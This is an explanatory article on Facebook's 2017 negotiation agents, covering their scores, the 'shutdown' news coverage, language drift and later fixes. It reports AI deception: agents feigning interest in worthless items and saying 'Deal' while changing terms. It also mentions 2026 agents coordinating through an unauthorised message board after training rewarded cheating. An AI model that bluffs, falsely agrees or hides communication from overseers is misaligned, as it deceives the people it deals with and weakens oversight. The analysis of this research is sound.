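The agent opened by offering the balls in return for the hat and the book. The person refused, asked for the book and offered everything else. The agent replied "Ok" but then repeated its original demand. The person asked if that meant getting all the balls, the agent confirmed it, and they agreed to the deal. The agent scored 10 and the person scored 6.

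Both players scored higher because the agent held out. The person's counter-offer would have given the person only the book, worth 3 points, and left the agent with 4. The agent's opening offer was already worth 6 to the person, who may have misread the values or been bluffing. The imitation model might have accepted the counter-offer.

The agent compromised in another published dialogue, over three books, three hats and a ball. It valued each hat at 2 and the other objects at 1 each. The person valued each book at 2 and the other objects at 1 each. Both started by claiming all the books and hats. The person then insisted on the books and at least one other object, and the agent offered one book and the ball. The person finally offered to take only the three books, and the agent accepted.

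| Division on the table | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's opening claim: all the books and hats | 9 | 1 |
| Agent's offer: one book and the ball to the person | 8 | 3 |
| Final deal: all the books to the person | 7 | 6 |

The agent gave up 2 points from its opening claim, and the person gained 5. The person proposed the final exchange, and the agent accepted it.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the agent held out or compromised. On average, the RL+rollouts agent's dialogues with people lasted 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model and 6.6 for human pairs. Lewis and colleagues read the longer dialogues as a sign that the agent accepted deals less quickly and bargained harder. But a longer dialogue could contain either a productive exchange of offers or the same demand repeated.

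The researchers also checked whether the agents could write anything new. When two imitation models talked to each other, 76% of their messages already appeared in the training data. Much of this repetition is unsurprising, because the game has only three types of item and a message may be just "deal". The researchers read the other 24% and found that the overwhelming majority were fluent English sentences on their own. Facebook presented this as evidence that the models could generalise when necessary, but the evidence is modest because a new, fluent sentence may not make sense at that point in the negotiation. The count also covers only the imitation model, and perplexity on human messages rose slightly after reinforcement learning.

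### Whether the best agent matched people

Facebook announced that its best agent, which combined reinforcement learning (RL) with rollouts, had "matched" human negotiators and got better deals about as often as worse ones. According to the paper, this agent scored higher than its human partners. The technology news site VentureBeat reported a result "as good or better than people". In the New Scientist article *Chatbots learn how to negotiate and drive a hard bargain*, Reynolds (2017) wrote that the bot had scored slightly worse than the people it played. That description fits the RL+rollouts agent less well than the imitation model with rollouts, which scored 5.2 to its partners' 5.4.

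The claim that the agent matched people is true if it is compared with the people it negotiated with. The RL+rollouts agent averaged 4.6 points and its partners 4.2. Lewis and colleagues plotted this difference for each agent in their talk slides, where each agent looks better than the one before: −1.1 for the imitation model, −0.7 for the RL agent, −0.2 for the imitation model with rollouts and +0.4 for the RL+rollouts agent.

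The agent's own score barely changed, from 4.7 for the imitation model to 4.6 for the RL+rollouts agent. The difference between the agent's score and its human partners' score changed sign because the partners' average fell from 5.8 to 4.2. Reynolds described the aim of the game as scoring more than the opponent, which the RL+rollouts agent did. But FAIR's rules reward only a player's own points, so under them it did slightly worse than the imitation model, which had never been trained to win.

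The agent also did worse than people do with one another. Human pairs averaged 6.0 points each, 1.4 more than the agent got from human partners. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the 6.0 comes from the earlier data collection, not a control group in the same test. Yarats and Lewis included such a group in their 2018 study, which randomly assigned participants to a model or another person. People scored 6.64 against each other, and a model similar to FAIR's 2017 design scored 6.99 with rollouts. An agent of this general kind may well be able to match people, but the 2017 figures do not establish that.

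The announcement also contrasted people, who sometimes walk away, with a model that "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome". In the paper's results, 42.8% of that model's dialogues with people ended without an agreed deal. The paper gives only averages, which can't confirm the other statement, that the agent got better deals as often as worse ones.

The paper also doesn't report how many conversations each agent had with people, and it gives no error bars to show how far chance could have shifted the results. The RL+rollouts agent scored 0 in about 43% of games and averaged 8 in the rest. By a rough calculation, if each agent had 100 conversations, chance alone would typically shift that agent's overall average by about 0.4 points. The RL agent's 0.4-point deficit against the imitation model would then mean little, and so would the RL+rollouts agent's 0.4-point lead over its partners.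 Reliably distinguishing scores this close would take several hundred conversations per agent.

The drop in agreement is much larger. With 100 conversations each, the fall from 76.5% for the imitation model to 57.2% for the RL+rollouts agent would be about three times the expected chance error. Agreement also fell both times that FAIR added reinforcement learning, by 9 percentage points without rollouts and 15 with them. This is fairly strong evidence that the tougher agents lost more deals with people, but the evidence for ranking the four agents by points is much weaker.

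Papers on later experiments with the game give their sample sizes. Chawla and colleagues collected nearly 100 conversations with people for each of their agents, and Zhang and colleagues collected 1,000 across four agents. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a study with 547 games between people and five agents, and 483 between pairs of people for comparison. DeepMind's ethics committee reviewed the study.

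## Feigned interest in worthless items: what was observed

When Lewis and colleagues read their agents' conversations, they found "numerous cases" of feigned interest, in which an agent requested a worthless item and later conceded it. They described deceit as a complex skill that requires guessing what someone else believes, and that children acquire fairly late. They wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

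The researchers reported "numerous" cases of feigned interest but gave no count. They also didn't say how many conversations they had looked through or which of the four agents produced the cases, writing only "our models". The published evidence for feigned interest in 2017 is therefore the one example they printed, a conversation of five short messages.

### The printed conversation

The RL+rollouts agent negotiated with a person over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and the books and ball were worth nothing. Each book was worth 1 point to the person, and the hats and ball were worth 2 points each.

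The agent opened by offering the ball in return for "everything else", which would have given the agent all 10 of its points and left the person with 2. The person refused, adding that the ball was "not going to give me anything". The ball was in fact worth 2 points to the person, who may have been bluffing, misreading the values or complaining that 2 points was too little. The agent then asked for the hats and offered the rest, and the person accepted.

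| Division | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's opening: all the books and hats to the agent | 10 | 2 |
| Final deal: both hats to the agent | 10 | 6 |
| A split nobody proposed: one hat each, the rest to the person | 5 | 8 |

In Lewis and colleagues' interpretation, the agent's early interest in the books let it compromise later and still get the maximum score. The two offers are consistent with this. The second gave the person four more books than the first, which raised the person's share by 4 points and left the agent's own score unchanged. A person who took the opening demand as sincere would have thought the agent was giving something up.

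Other details fit feigned interest less well. The agent never mentioned the books by name or claimed that they were worth anything to it or that losing them hurt. Only the words "everything else" imply its interest in them. It also gave away the ball, which was equally worthless to it, in its first message. The person made the only false statement about an item's value.

It's also unclear whether first showing interest in the books helped the agent. Its second message offered the person 6 points, the average score among human pairs, and the person accepted at once. The person might have accepted the same offer just as quickly if it had come first, or might have treated it as a starting point and asked for one of the hats, which could have left the agent with 5 points instead of 10. Nobody tested this. An experimenter could give the same items and values to a few hundred people, open with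 a request for the hats in half the games and for "everything else" in the other half, and compare the agent's scores.

The person may have accepted quickly because of how workers were paid. Liao and colleagues found that FAIR's pay terms for the human dialogues encouraged workers to finish games as fast as possible. If the same terms applied in the tests, a person offered 6 points had little reason to keep negotiating for a hat.

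### Where the behaviour could have come from

The 2017 accounts differ on how the agents learned the tactic. In its announcement, Facebook described it as something "people use regularly", but also as something the bot had discovered. According to a June 2017 Quartz article, Facebook wasn't sure whether the agent had learned it from human hagglers or found it by accident. Reynolds credited it to the hybrid bot that could plan several steps ahead. In Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal*, Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the FAIR paper, credited the practice games the bots played with each other.

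Batra pointed out that no human had programmed the behaviour and that the researchers "never even had annotations" for such a strategy. That rules out a hand-written bluffing rule, but the imitation model could still have learned to bluff from the unannotated human conversations.

Some human players asked for items they had no use for, such as one who opened by requesting two hats worth 0. A model trained to imitate such players should sometimes do the same. Lewis and colleagues argue that a deceptive message would be improbable under the imitation model because the players were "generally honest", but the researchers did not measure the players' honesty.

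Their view has some indirect support. When Chawla and colleagues tested their opponent model on FAIR's human dialogues, it correctly predicted a player's full ranking of the items from the player's first two messages 61% to 64% of the time, depending on what other data they trained it on, compared with 16% for random guessing. It would be hard to do that well if players constantly asked for things they didn't want. Players could still have bluffed occasionally, and the test covered only dialogues with at least four messages in which the three types of item had different values. FAIR's payment terms also support the view, because workers in a hurry have little reason to use a tactic that adds a round of bargaining.

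If feints led to higher scores in practice games, reinforcement learning would make them more likely. It would strengthen the request less than the later concession, because the discount gives earlier words less weight. In the printed conversation, "everything" comes 18 words before "hats", so if this had been a practice game, it would have received about 40% of the weight given to "hats" (0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40).

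A bigger problem for this explanation is that the frozen practice partner gave in easily. The agent could usually get what it wanted just by asking, so it seldom needed to fake a concession.

Rollouts can select a feint that scores well in simulation, but only if it is among the ten candidate messages. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of being a feint. The chance that at least one of the ten is a feint is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 40%. Rollouts can therefore make a rare tactic up to ten times as common, but the network must already be able to produce it, whether from human examples or from reward training. More than one of these explanations could be true.

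The agent may have been indifferent to the books. Its score counts only its own points, so asking for books that are worth nothing to it doesn't change the score, as long as the partner still agrees to a deal.

Suppose the agent compares a request for the hats with a request for everything except the ball, and the simulated partner accepts both in all five endings, giving the agent 10 points every time. The two messages then tie, apart from small differences in the program's confidence about the final split, so the choice between them is nearly random. If a real partner objects, the agent has a reason to keep insisting on the hats but not the books. The transcript would look like a bluff followed by a concession, even if asking for the books never improved the agent's prospects.

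Indifference alone could produce many cases that look like feigned interest. For example, an agent might play 1,000 games and have a worthless item in 400 of them. If it ignores the item's value when making its opening demand, it might ask for the item in half of those games. If its partners then object and it holds out only for what it values, it would request the item and then concede it in up to 200 games.

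In FAIR's results, the RL+rollouts agent kept items worth 0 to it in at most 25% of its agreed deals with the imitation model and 18% of those with people. These are the shares of deals that were wasteful, and any deal in which the agent keeps a worthless item is wasteful because the partner could have used that item. In most deals, then, the agent either never asked for worthless items or let them go, but we can't tell which from the final splits.

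### The missing count

The most useful evidence would be a count of how often each of FAIR's four agents, and the human players, asked for items worth nothing to them, and how often they later gave those items up, because the possible explanations predict different counts.

| Possible origin | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Copying people | People and the imitation model ask for worthless items about equally often, and reward training and rollouts add little |
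| Reward training | The RL agent asks more often than the imitation model, even when neither uses rollouts |
| Rollouts | Both the imitation model and the RL agent ask more often when they use rollouts |
| Indifference | Agents ask for worthless items about as readily as for items worth a point or two, and doing so doesn't improve their final scores |

The comparison would have to account for the fact that the agents trained for reward demanded more in general. They would probably request more worthless items even if they had not learned to bluff. A researcher could check this by also counting requests for items worth 1 or 2 points. If both kinds of request rise together, the agent has started demanding more overall. If requests for worthless items rise much faster, and mostly when those items are valuable to the partner, a learned feint becomes more plausible.

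Researchers could retrain the agents and record what they ask for, since Facebook released its code and the public dataset lists both players' values beside each human dialogue. They could also save the scores the program gives all ten candidate messages before it sends one. If requests for worthless items consistently scored higher than plain requests for the valuable ones, that would be good evidence that the search favoured them for a reason.

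Researchers have used simple text searches to study this game. Yarats and Lewis, for example, searched for messages that mentioned items missing from the pool. But a search for "book" would miss FAIR's own example, because the agent wrote only "everything else". Someone would also have to read a sample of the dialogues.

Later studies have measured dishonesty in the same game without supplying this count. They tested large language models, the much bigger networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead of FAIR's agents. Liao and colleagues came closest, using one language model to check another's messages for false claims about an item's value, impossible proposals, and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. As the tested model practised against itself under the game's usual rules, the share of messages with any of these faults fell from 27% to 6%. These faults include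 plain mistakes as well as lies. The checks would also miss the behaviour in FAIR's example, because the agent's opening would pass all three, although the person's remark about the ball would fail the first.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, used a language model to flag deceptive messages, and it flagged about 40% of those in this game. They did not report requests for worthless items separately. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, sorted agents' misbehaviour towards the other side into inaccurate statements about the state of the negotiation, made-up urgency and offers of things outside the game, with no category for feigned interest.

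Some retellings of the 2017 result go further than the evidence. Liao and colleagues wrote that the earlier work found self-play increased the rate of lying, but Lewis and colleagues never published a rate, before or after training. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled others, described the agent as having a "deceptive plan" to feign interest and later pretend to compromise. FAIR's agent stores no such plan, because it runs new simulations before each message. A simulation of its opening demand could have included the later concession, and this could have helped lead the agent to choose that demand. Lewis and colleagues didn't publish the simulations, so nobody can check whether this happened.

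### When agents gave worthless items away

Lewis and colleagues printed three conversations between the RL+rollouts agent and people. In one, every item was worth something to the agent, so it had no chance to feign interest. The one with the books suggests feigned interest, but the stubborn negotiation is evidence against it. In that negotiation, the balls were worth 0 to the agent and 6 points in total to the person. The agent could have demanded the balls and then traded them for items that were worth points to it, but it offered them in its first message.

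In a dialogue that Yarats and Lewis published in 2018, two of their newer agents, both using rollouts, had to divide one book, one hat and four balls. The first agent valued the book at 9, the hat at 1 and the balls at 0. The second valued the book at 0, the hat at 6 and each ball at 1.

The first agent opened by asking for the book and the hat and offering all the balls. When its partner asked for the hat and two balls, it replied, "The balls are worthless," and repeated its demand. The balls were worthless to the first agent but worth 4 points to its partner, so pretending to want them might have been useful. The agent instead revealed its lack of interest in them.

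The second agent had an even better opportunity. The book was worthless to it but worth 9 points to its partner, so it could have demanded the book and then asked for a lot in return for giving it up. It never asked for the book. The agents agreed that the first would take the book, for 9 points, and the second would take everything else, for 10.

In this negotiation, neither agent feigned interest in the balls or the book, the only items worth 0 to either player. The exchange still wasn't especially candid, because the first agent insisted that it needed the hat, which was worth only 1 point to it, and at one stage declared that there was no deal, but later gave up the hat.

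Yarats and Lewis chose this dialogue to show an agent trying several times to win an item before compromising, so it is no more representative than the one with the books. The 2018 agents also had a different design. But these examples show that agents using rollouts didn't feign interest every time they had the chance, though not how often they did.

### Saying "Deal" and changing the terms

Lewis and colleagues described another misleading behavior, which attracted much less attention. The RL+rollouts agent often agreed falsely, beginning a message with words such as "I agree" or "Deal" and then proposing different terms. In an example from Yarats and Lewis, one player offers two hats and the other replies, in effect, "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats".

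The 2017 paper traces false agreement to the human dialogues. People usually wrote "I agree" near the end of a negotiation, and their partners rarely kept bargaining afterwards. The imitation model learned this pattern, so when an agent with rollouts tests a message that begins with "Deal", the simulated partner tends to stop arguing and accept whatever terms follow.

In an invented example, each hat is worth 3 points to the agent, and its partner has offered two. A plain request for three hats gets the agent all three in three of the five simulations and two in the others, for an average of 7.8 points. The same request with "Okay deal" in front gets all three hats every time, for an average of 9. Without the adjustment for uncertainty about the final split, the agent would therefore send the second message.

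Lewis and colleagues suggested that both rollouts and reinforcement learning encouraged false agreement. In their 2018 analysis, Yarats and Lewis found it only in models that used rollouts to plan. They didn't publish how often it occurred, and their models differed from the 2017 agents. But their comparison of models with and without planning makes the link between planning and false agreement better documented than any link between planning and feigned interest, for which nobody has published such a comparison.

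The 2017 conversations also contain traces of false agreement. In both the stubborn negotiation and the one that ended in a compromise, the agent answered the person's request with "Ok" and then proposed something else. These cases are borderline because people also say "ok" just to show they have heard.

False agreement, in which an agent says "Deal" while changing the terms, could mislead a partner at least as directly as asking for unwanted books. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless classed it as a "linguistic error" and discussed it as a problem of coherence. The agents' human partners found it frustrating. Yarats and Lewis reported that it worked against their own models but expected it to annoy people. It could also lose the agent points, because a partner who misses the new terms may enter the old ones, which would void the deal.

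## The drift away from English and the shutdown story of summer 2017

Lewis and colleagues mentioned the drift away from English in only one sentence of their paper, reporting that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". They gave no example or measurement, and the agents they published had trained with a partner that was not updated. More than six weeks later, newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an artificial intelligence for inventing its own language.

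### Why the words drifted

The reward depends only on the final split, so an agent earns the same 8 points whether it writes "I'd like the balls, please" or "balls to me to me", as long as both lead to the same deal. REINFORCE then makes every word the agent wrote in that game more likely, including useless ones.

An invented example shows how this can carry two learning agents away from English:

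1. An agent draws its words at random according to its probabilities, so now and then it writes something odd, such as "balls to me to me".
2. The partner happens to concede the balls, and the agent scores 8 points when its running average is 5.4.
3. Training makes the whole message more probable. Later words get more weight, so the stray "to me" at the end gains slightly more than the sensible beginning.
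4. The odd message turns up in more games. The partner is learning too, so it becomes more likely to repeat whatever reply earned it points after that message.
5. The message now works between these two agents, and the next oddity builds on it.

This can happen even if the reward doesn't favour odd wording. Over many games, the updates that make a useless "to me" more likely should roughly cancel those that make it less likely, but for the same reason the reward doesn't reverse changes in wording that arise by chance.

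A frozen partner interrupts the process at step 4, because it keeps responding the way it learned to from the human dialogues. A message unlike anything in those dialogues will often get an unhelpful reply, or lead the two sides to choose different splits, so that neither gets any points. The agent therefore tends to score better if it keeps using words the way people do.

The protection is incomplete because an agent might still find strange wording that draws generous replies from the frozen network. The imitation updates, which Facebook described as a way to prevent the algorithm from developing its own language, address this more directly. Lewis and colleagues didn't report results with only one of the two safeguards, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

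Later work on other tasks supports this account. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) attributes drift to speakers and listeners learning at the same time and adapting to habits that only the pair shares. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) describe drift as a general problem in which dialogue agents trained for success at a task slowly lose the grammar and meaning they learned from people.

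Drift can also occur without a conflict of interest. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports dramatic drift between two translation programs that worked together through an intermediate language and had nothing to gain by confusing each other.

### How much drift remained

With both safeguards, the RL agent drifted only slightly from human usage. Its perplexity on human messages from the test scenarios was 5.86, about 7% higher than the imitation model's 5.47.

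Lewis and colleagues also tested the agents on whole messages. They had each agent rank the 2,083 different messages that people had written in the test dialogues at a given point in a conversation, then recorded the rank of the message the person had sent at that point. A lower rank number means the agent's preferences were closer to the person's, and a random ordering would average about 1,042.

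| Agent | Perplexity | Average rank of the person's real message |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 5.47 | 521.8 |
| RL agent | 5.86 | 517.6 |
| Imitation model with rollouts | Not reported | 844.1 |
| RL+rollouts agent | Not reported | 859.8 |

Reward training did not worsen the agent's result on the ranking test, which measures how highly the agent ranks the human reply. Rollouts made that ranking much worse, but they did not make the agent's English worse, because they only choose among messages the network has already written. An agent that plans may refuse an offer that most people would accept, and so rank the human reply low. Lewis and colleagues warned that some of the 7% rise in perplexity may also reflect strategy.

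FAIR published no such figures for the pairs in which both agents learned. Lewis later told the fact-checking site Snopes that those agents started using words in unusual ways after "thousands of conversations with each other". The published agents' reward training also took thousands of conversations, so the drift may have appeared during a training run of normal length.

### The Bob and Alice transcript

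In The Atlantic on 20 June 2017, the journalist Adrienne LaFrance published the exchange that made the episode famous. It is not in the paper or in Facebook's announcement.

LaFrance had written about the experiment the week before, after noticing what she called a "buried line" in Facebook's report. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) reported on that first article on 16 June, before any sample of the language was public. Readers were somewhat alarmed and wanted to see the language, so LaFrance printed one of the negotiations in her second article. Poetry Foundation's *'balls have zero to me to me...'* (2017) reprinted the negotiation the next day.

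The two agents appear as Bob and Alice. Bob's first message is "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. Alice's reply begins "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me" until it ends on "to". Bob then says "you i everything else", with more full stops, and Alice replies "balls have a ball to me", again followed by repetitions of "to me".

The printed exchange has twelve messages, six from each agent. Bob's differ mostly in how many times "i" appears. Alice's are nearly identical. Four begin "balls have zero" (one uses the digit 0), and the other two begin "balls have a ball".

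The drifted agents seem to have kept pieces of ordinary bargaining English but lost most of the grammar that connected them. A human player might well write that the balls are worth zero "to me", and FAIR's English-writing agent asked for "everything else" in the conversation about the books.

The text changed slightly as it spread. In the version Fast Company printed in July, Bob's opening line is "I can can I I everything else", with a second "can" and one fewer "I" after it than the longer lines would suggest. Small changes like this matter because several people tried to decode the messages by counting words.

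### Whether the messages meant anything

Dhruv Batra, a FAIR researcher, suggested to Fast Company that an agent could repeat a word to indicate a quantity. For example, writing "the" five times might mean that the agent wanted five copies of an item. Batra was illustrating how a code could work, not translating the transcript.

Others later offered translations. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) reads "i i can i i i everything else" as a proposal to take three items and leave the rest. Quartz's *Facebook didn't kill its language-building AI because it was too smart* guessed that "iii" might stand for "want" or for the name of an object. IFLScience repeated the counting idea but added that nobody could translate the language. Neither Kahn nor Quartz gives evidence from other dialogues, and their translations can't both be right.

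The counting idea also fits Alice's messages badly. Most of them repeat "to me" eight times, but a pool in this game has only five to seven items in total. The idea fits Bob's messages a little better, although Kahn has to ignore the two "i"s at the start of the line.

A more mundane explanation is that the network got stuck in a loop. This can happen to networks that write one word at a time, because after "to me to me" the most likely next words may be "to me" again. In the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), the linguist Mark Liberman found the transcript strikingly similar to what Google Translate produced when people fed it nonsense. Several messages also end in "to", which suggests that the agent hit a length limit in the middle of a loop.

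Alice's messages in this transcript run to about 20 words, more than twice the human average, although many reports called the messages a shorthand. Some reports also called them more efficient than English, but FAIR published no measurement to support that claim.

The evidence that the messages carried meaning is second-hand. A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a deal. The technology blog Geeks Are Sexy reported that changing one agent's goals changed both the conversation and its outcome, though it gave no source. But LaFrance thought the agents in the transcript were getting nowhere, and Geeks Are Sexy wrote that agents often struggled to resolve deadlocks in such exchanges.

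A deal requires some coordination. In a pool with 24 possible splits, two agents entering splits at random would match only about 4% of the time. But the spokesperson gave no success rate, and agents can coordinate without telling each other what they want. If both had learned to give everything to whichever agent wrote first, they would agree every time.

The report about changed goals is also weaker evidence of communication than it sounds. FAIR's network receives the agent's goals at every word, so new goals can change its messages even if the partner learns nothing from those messages. The part of the network that enters the final split also receives the goals, so the outcome can change without any communication. A better test, which FAIR did not publish, would keep one agent's goals fixed, swap in a message that its partner wrote under different goals, and check whether the first agent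 responded sensibly.

Lewis told Snopes that "in some sense" the agents had a simple language that people found hard to understand. Liberman accepted the word "language" in the loose sense of machine language, but doubted that the system had anything like human words, phrases and sentences. He also noted that there wasn't enough information to tell. Most likely, the messages mixed a few crude signals with a lot of padding.

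A small vocabulary would not by itself have stopped the agents from bargaining. When Liao and colleagues trained much larger language models on a version of this game, the dialogues became shorter and less varied, but the models could still play successfully with people.

### When invented codes resemble language

Batra also co-wrote a more controlled study of invented codes that came out in the same month as the negotiation paper. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave meaningless symbols to agents that started with no language.

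In their game, one agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The other agent can't see the object but has to name two of its properties, such as colour and shape, after two rounds of questions and answers. Both agents receive 1 point if the final answer is right and lose 10 if it is wrong, and both learn through REINFORCE.

The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and kept the rest for testing. In every version of the game, the agents learned to play almost perfectly on the training objects. The codes they invented depended on how many symbols they had and how much they could remember.

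| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Can the answering agent remember the first round? | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | Each object has its own pairs of symbols, and the answers mostly ignore the questions |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | A symbol's meaning depends on the question and the round |
| 3 | 4 | No | Each question symbol stands for one property, and each answer symbol for one value of it |

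With 64 symbols, the agents in effect memorised a codebook. This worked for objects in the codebook, but they succeeded on only 25.6% of new ones. Guessing both values at random would succeed about 6% of the time.

Cutting the answer symbols to 12 was not enough to produce something like language. The agents still used arbitrary codes, which they could do because two rounds of 12 symbols allow 144 combinations and any one task required them to distinguish only 16 pairs of values.

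In the last version, the answering agent had four symbols and no memory of the previous round, so it had to answer each question separately. The symbol 1 now meant blue whenever the question was about colour, in either round. Linguists call a code like this compositional because the meaning of a message comes from the meanings of its parts. An agent using such a code can describe a combination it has never seen, but these agents still made mistakes on some new objects.

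FAIR's negotiating agents had neither restriction. They could use hundreds of English words and kept a running summary of the whole conversation. Kottur and colleagues' results therefore suggest that any code the agents developed would be closer to the codebook than to a language. Batra made a similar point in Fast Company, in a quotation reprinted by The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can't Understand*: "It's perfectly possible for a special token to mean a very complicated thought." Batra argued that people break ideas into simpler parts because their mental capacity is limited.

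The two experiments differ in ways that limit the comparison. Kottur and colleagues' agents shared a reward, so each benefited from being clear, while the negotiators wanted some of the same items and could gain by being vague or stubborn. The negotiators also started from English, so they had existing phrases to distort.

### From the June announcement to the July headlines

BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story changed over the summer. The table combines BOOM's timeline with the dates of the Atlantic articles.

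| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June | Facebook announces the research and describes both the drift and the remedy |
| By 16 June | LaFrance writes about the "buried line" |
| 20 June | LaFrance publishes the Bob and Alice transcript |
| 14 July | Fast Company's design site asks whether people should stop AI from inventing languages |
| 15 July | Elon Musk tells US governors that AI threatens human civilisation |
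| 24–25 July | Mark Zuckerberg calls such warnings irresponsible, and Musk replies that Zuckerberg's knowledge of AI is limited |
| 30 July–1 August | News outlets report that Facebook has shut down its AI |
| 31 July | Batra criticises the coverage in a Facebook post |

Fast Company's article reported that Facebook had chosen to require plain English, and quoted Lewis's reason: "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". It did not claim that anyone had panicked, but it called the missing reward for English a programming mistake. It also described the setup as a "generative adversarial network", a different technique in which one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them.

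Two weeks later, news outlets were describing this decision about training as an emergency. TechSpective's *Facebook AI Creates Its Own Language in Creepy Preview* (2017) reported on 31 July that Facebook had shut down an "artificial intelligence engine" after developers discovered its language. Gizmodo collected other examples, including a headline about engineers who "panic, pull plug on AI" and another about whether humans had just created Frankenstein.

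The BBC suggested that the argument between Musk and Zuckerberg may have revived the story, in a report reprinted by the Ghanaian radio station Citi 97.3 FM as *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (2017). Some outlets got the order of events wrong. BOOM found that the Indian news agency IANS had placed the incident a few days after the argument, although Facebook had already described it in mid-June.

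Facebook's own wording contributed to the story. The company announced that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", which sounds much grander than the paper's "divergence from human language". Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher interviewed for The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*, put some of the blame for AI hype on large corporate laboratories that promote their results aggressively.

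### What Facebook had stopped

In a post on 31 July, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Batra wrote that researchers had for decades studied agents that invent their own codes, though such agents might alarm outsiders, and that changing the settings of an experiment was not the same as unplugging an AI.

Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The researchers had stopped the experiments in which the agents misused English, then used additional techniques to get the behaviour they wanted. Lewis added that if this counted as shutting down AI, as the headlines claimed, then every AI researcher does the same whenever they stop a job on a machine.

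The shutdown headlines had a small basis in fact, since FAIR did end some training runs. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Fast Company article, told BOOM that the agents had been reprogrammed to use English, and that this probably meant briefly shutting them down.

The shutdown story was wrong about the reason and the timing. The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, which requires language people can understand. They had also made the change before they announced anything, so there was no runaway system to switch off at the end of July.

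Nor would the agents have gained anything by hiding their conversation from the researchers, since only the final split earned points.

Some corrections introduced new errors. The Register wrote that Facebook had found and fixed a software bug, but freezing a partner is a training choice, not a repair to faulty code. Quartz wrote that Facebook had abandoned the prototype and built a smarter bot, but the paper describes the same type of network under different training conditions. Quartz did make a good point when it suggested that the more worrying news might be that the successful, English-speaking agent had learned to lie.

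The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) kept its headline but later added a note explaining that Facebook had abandoned the experiment because the programs weren't doing the required work, not because anyone feared the results.

### The story in 2026

Kahn retold the episode in Fortune in February 2026 to correct the record, after some agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, caused new alarm by posting about private communication channels. Kahn pointed out that Facebook had not shut down its experiment out of fear, and that the two cases had different causes. The 2017 agents drifted because training kept changing them. The models behind the Moltbook agents were no longer learning, and probably wrote about secret channels because they had been trained on human text full of science fiction.

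That text presumably included the coverage of Bob and Alice. Batra, whom Kahn interviewed, described the result as "an echo of an echo of an echo". Kahn's article repeats the claim that the private language was the most efficient way for the bots to negotiate. FAIR's published results don't support that claim.

In *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice*, a September column in the New Indian Express, Tewari (2026) used the story as a warning and argued that competition leads AI companies to cut back on testing. Tewari's explanation of the drift is largely right, since the agents that drifted were rewarded for deals and not for good English. But Tewari also wrote that Facebook "had to shut down the duo", which neither the paper nor Lewis's account supports.

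The column presents Bob and Alice as the sort of problem that proper testing would catch. FAIR's researchers did catch it during ordinary development, and published it with the remedy. Tewari compares the episode with OpenAI agents that coordinated through an unauthorised message board in 2026, and calls that case "Bob and Alice, at industrial scale". Both cases involved badly chosen rewards, since by Tewari's account OpenAI concluded that its training had inadvertently rewarded the agents for cheating and for talking to one another. The comparison doesn't extend to language, because the message Tewari quotes from another group of OpenAI agents, a warning that someone was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, was in readable English.

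## Later repairs: choosing what to say apart from how to say it

FAIR's frozen partner and imitation updates limited language drift but did not remove its cause. The same parameters decided what an agent asked for and how it worded the request, so rewarding better bargaining could also make its English worse. Yarats and Lewis, who had both worked on the original agents, published this diagnosis in December 2017, and He and colleagues at Stanford University followed in 2018. Both teams split the agent into one part that chooses the content of a message and another that puts it into words, and used reinforcement learning to change only the first.

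### One network with two jobs

REINFORCE strengthens the wording of a successful message along with the decision behind it. Each parameter affects many words, so a change that makes the agent hold out for hats can also disturb its grammar in unrelated sentences.

Choosing each word separately also slows learning. In the human dialogues, each player wrote about 25 words over three or four messages. A word-level agent has to divide credit for the final score among about 25 choices, while an agent that chooses the content of a whole message at once makes only three or four. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi made this argument in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), where they tested their own way of separating content from wording on FAIR's game.

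### Fifty codes for each pool of items

Yarats and Lewis had a network learn its own categories of message. For each pool of items, it learned 50 numbered codes. The network gave each message in the human dialogues one code, then had to use the codes alone to predict the next message and the deal the players would reach if they stopped talking at that point. It did not have to reproduce the message itself, so differently worded messages could share a code if they had the same effect on the negotiation.

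To learn the codes, the program tried all 50 for each message and kept the one that best predicted what came next. It then adjusted the network to make that choice more likely for similar messages.

In a pool of two books, one hat and two balls, for example, one code covered both "i want the hat" and a longer message that asked for the hat and offered everything else. In a comparison version without this preliminary training, one code covered requests for two different deals: the hat and both balls, or both balls and a book.

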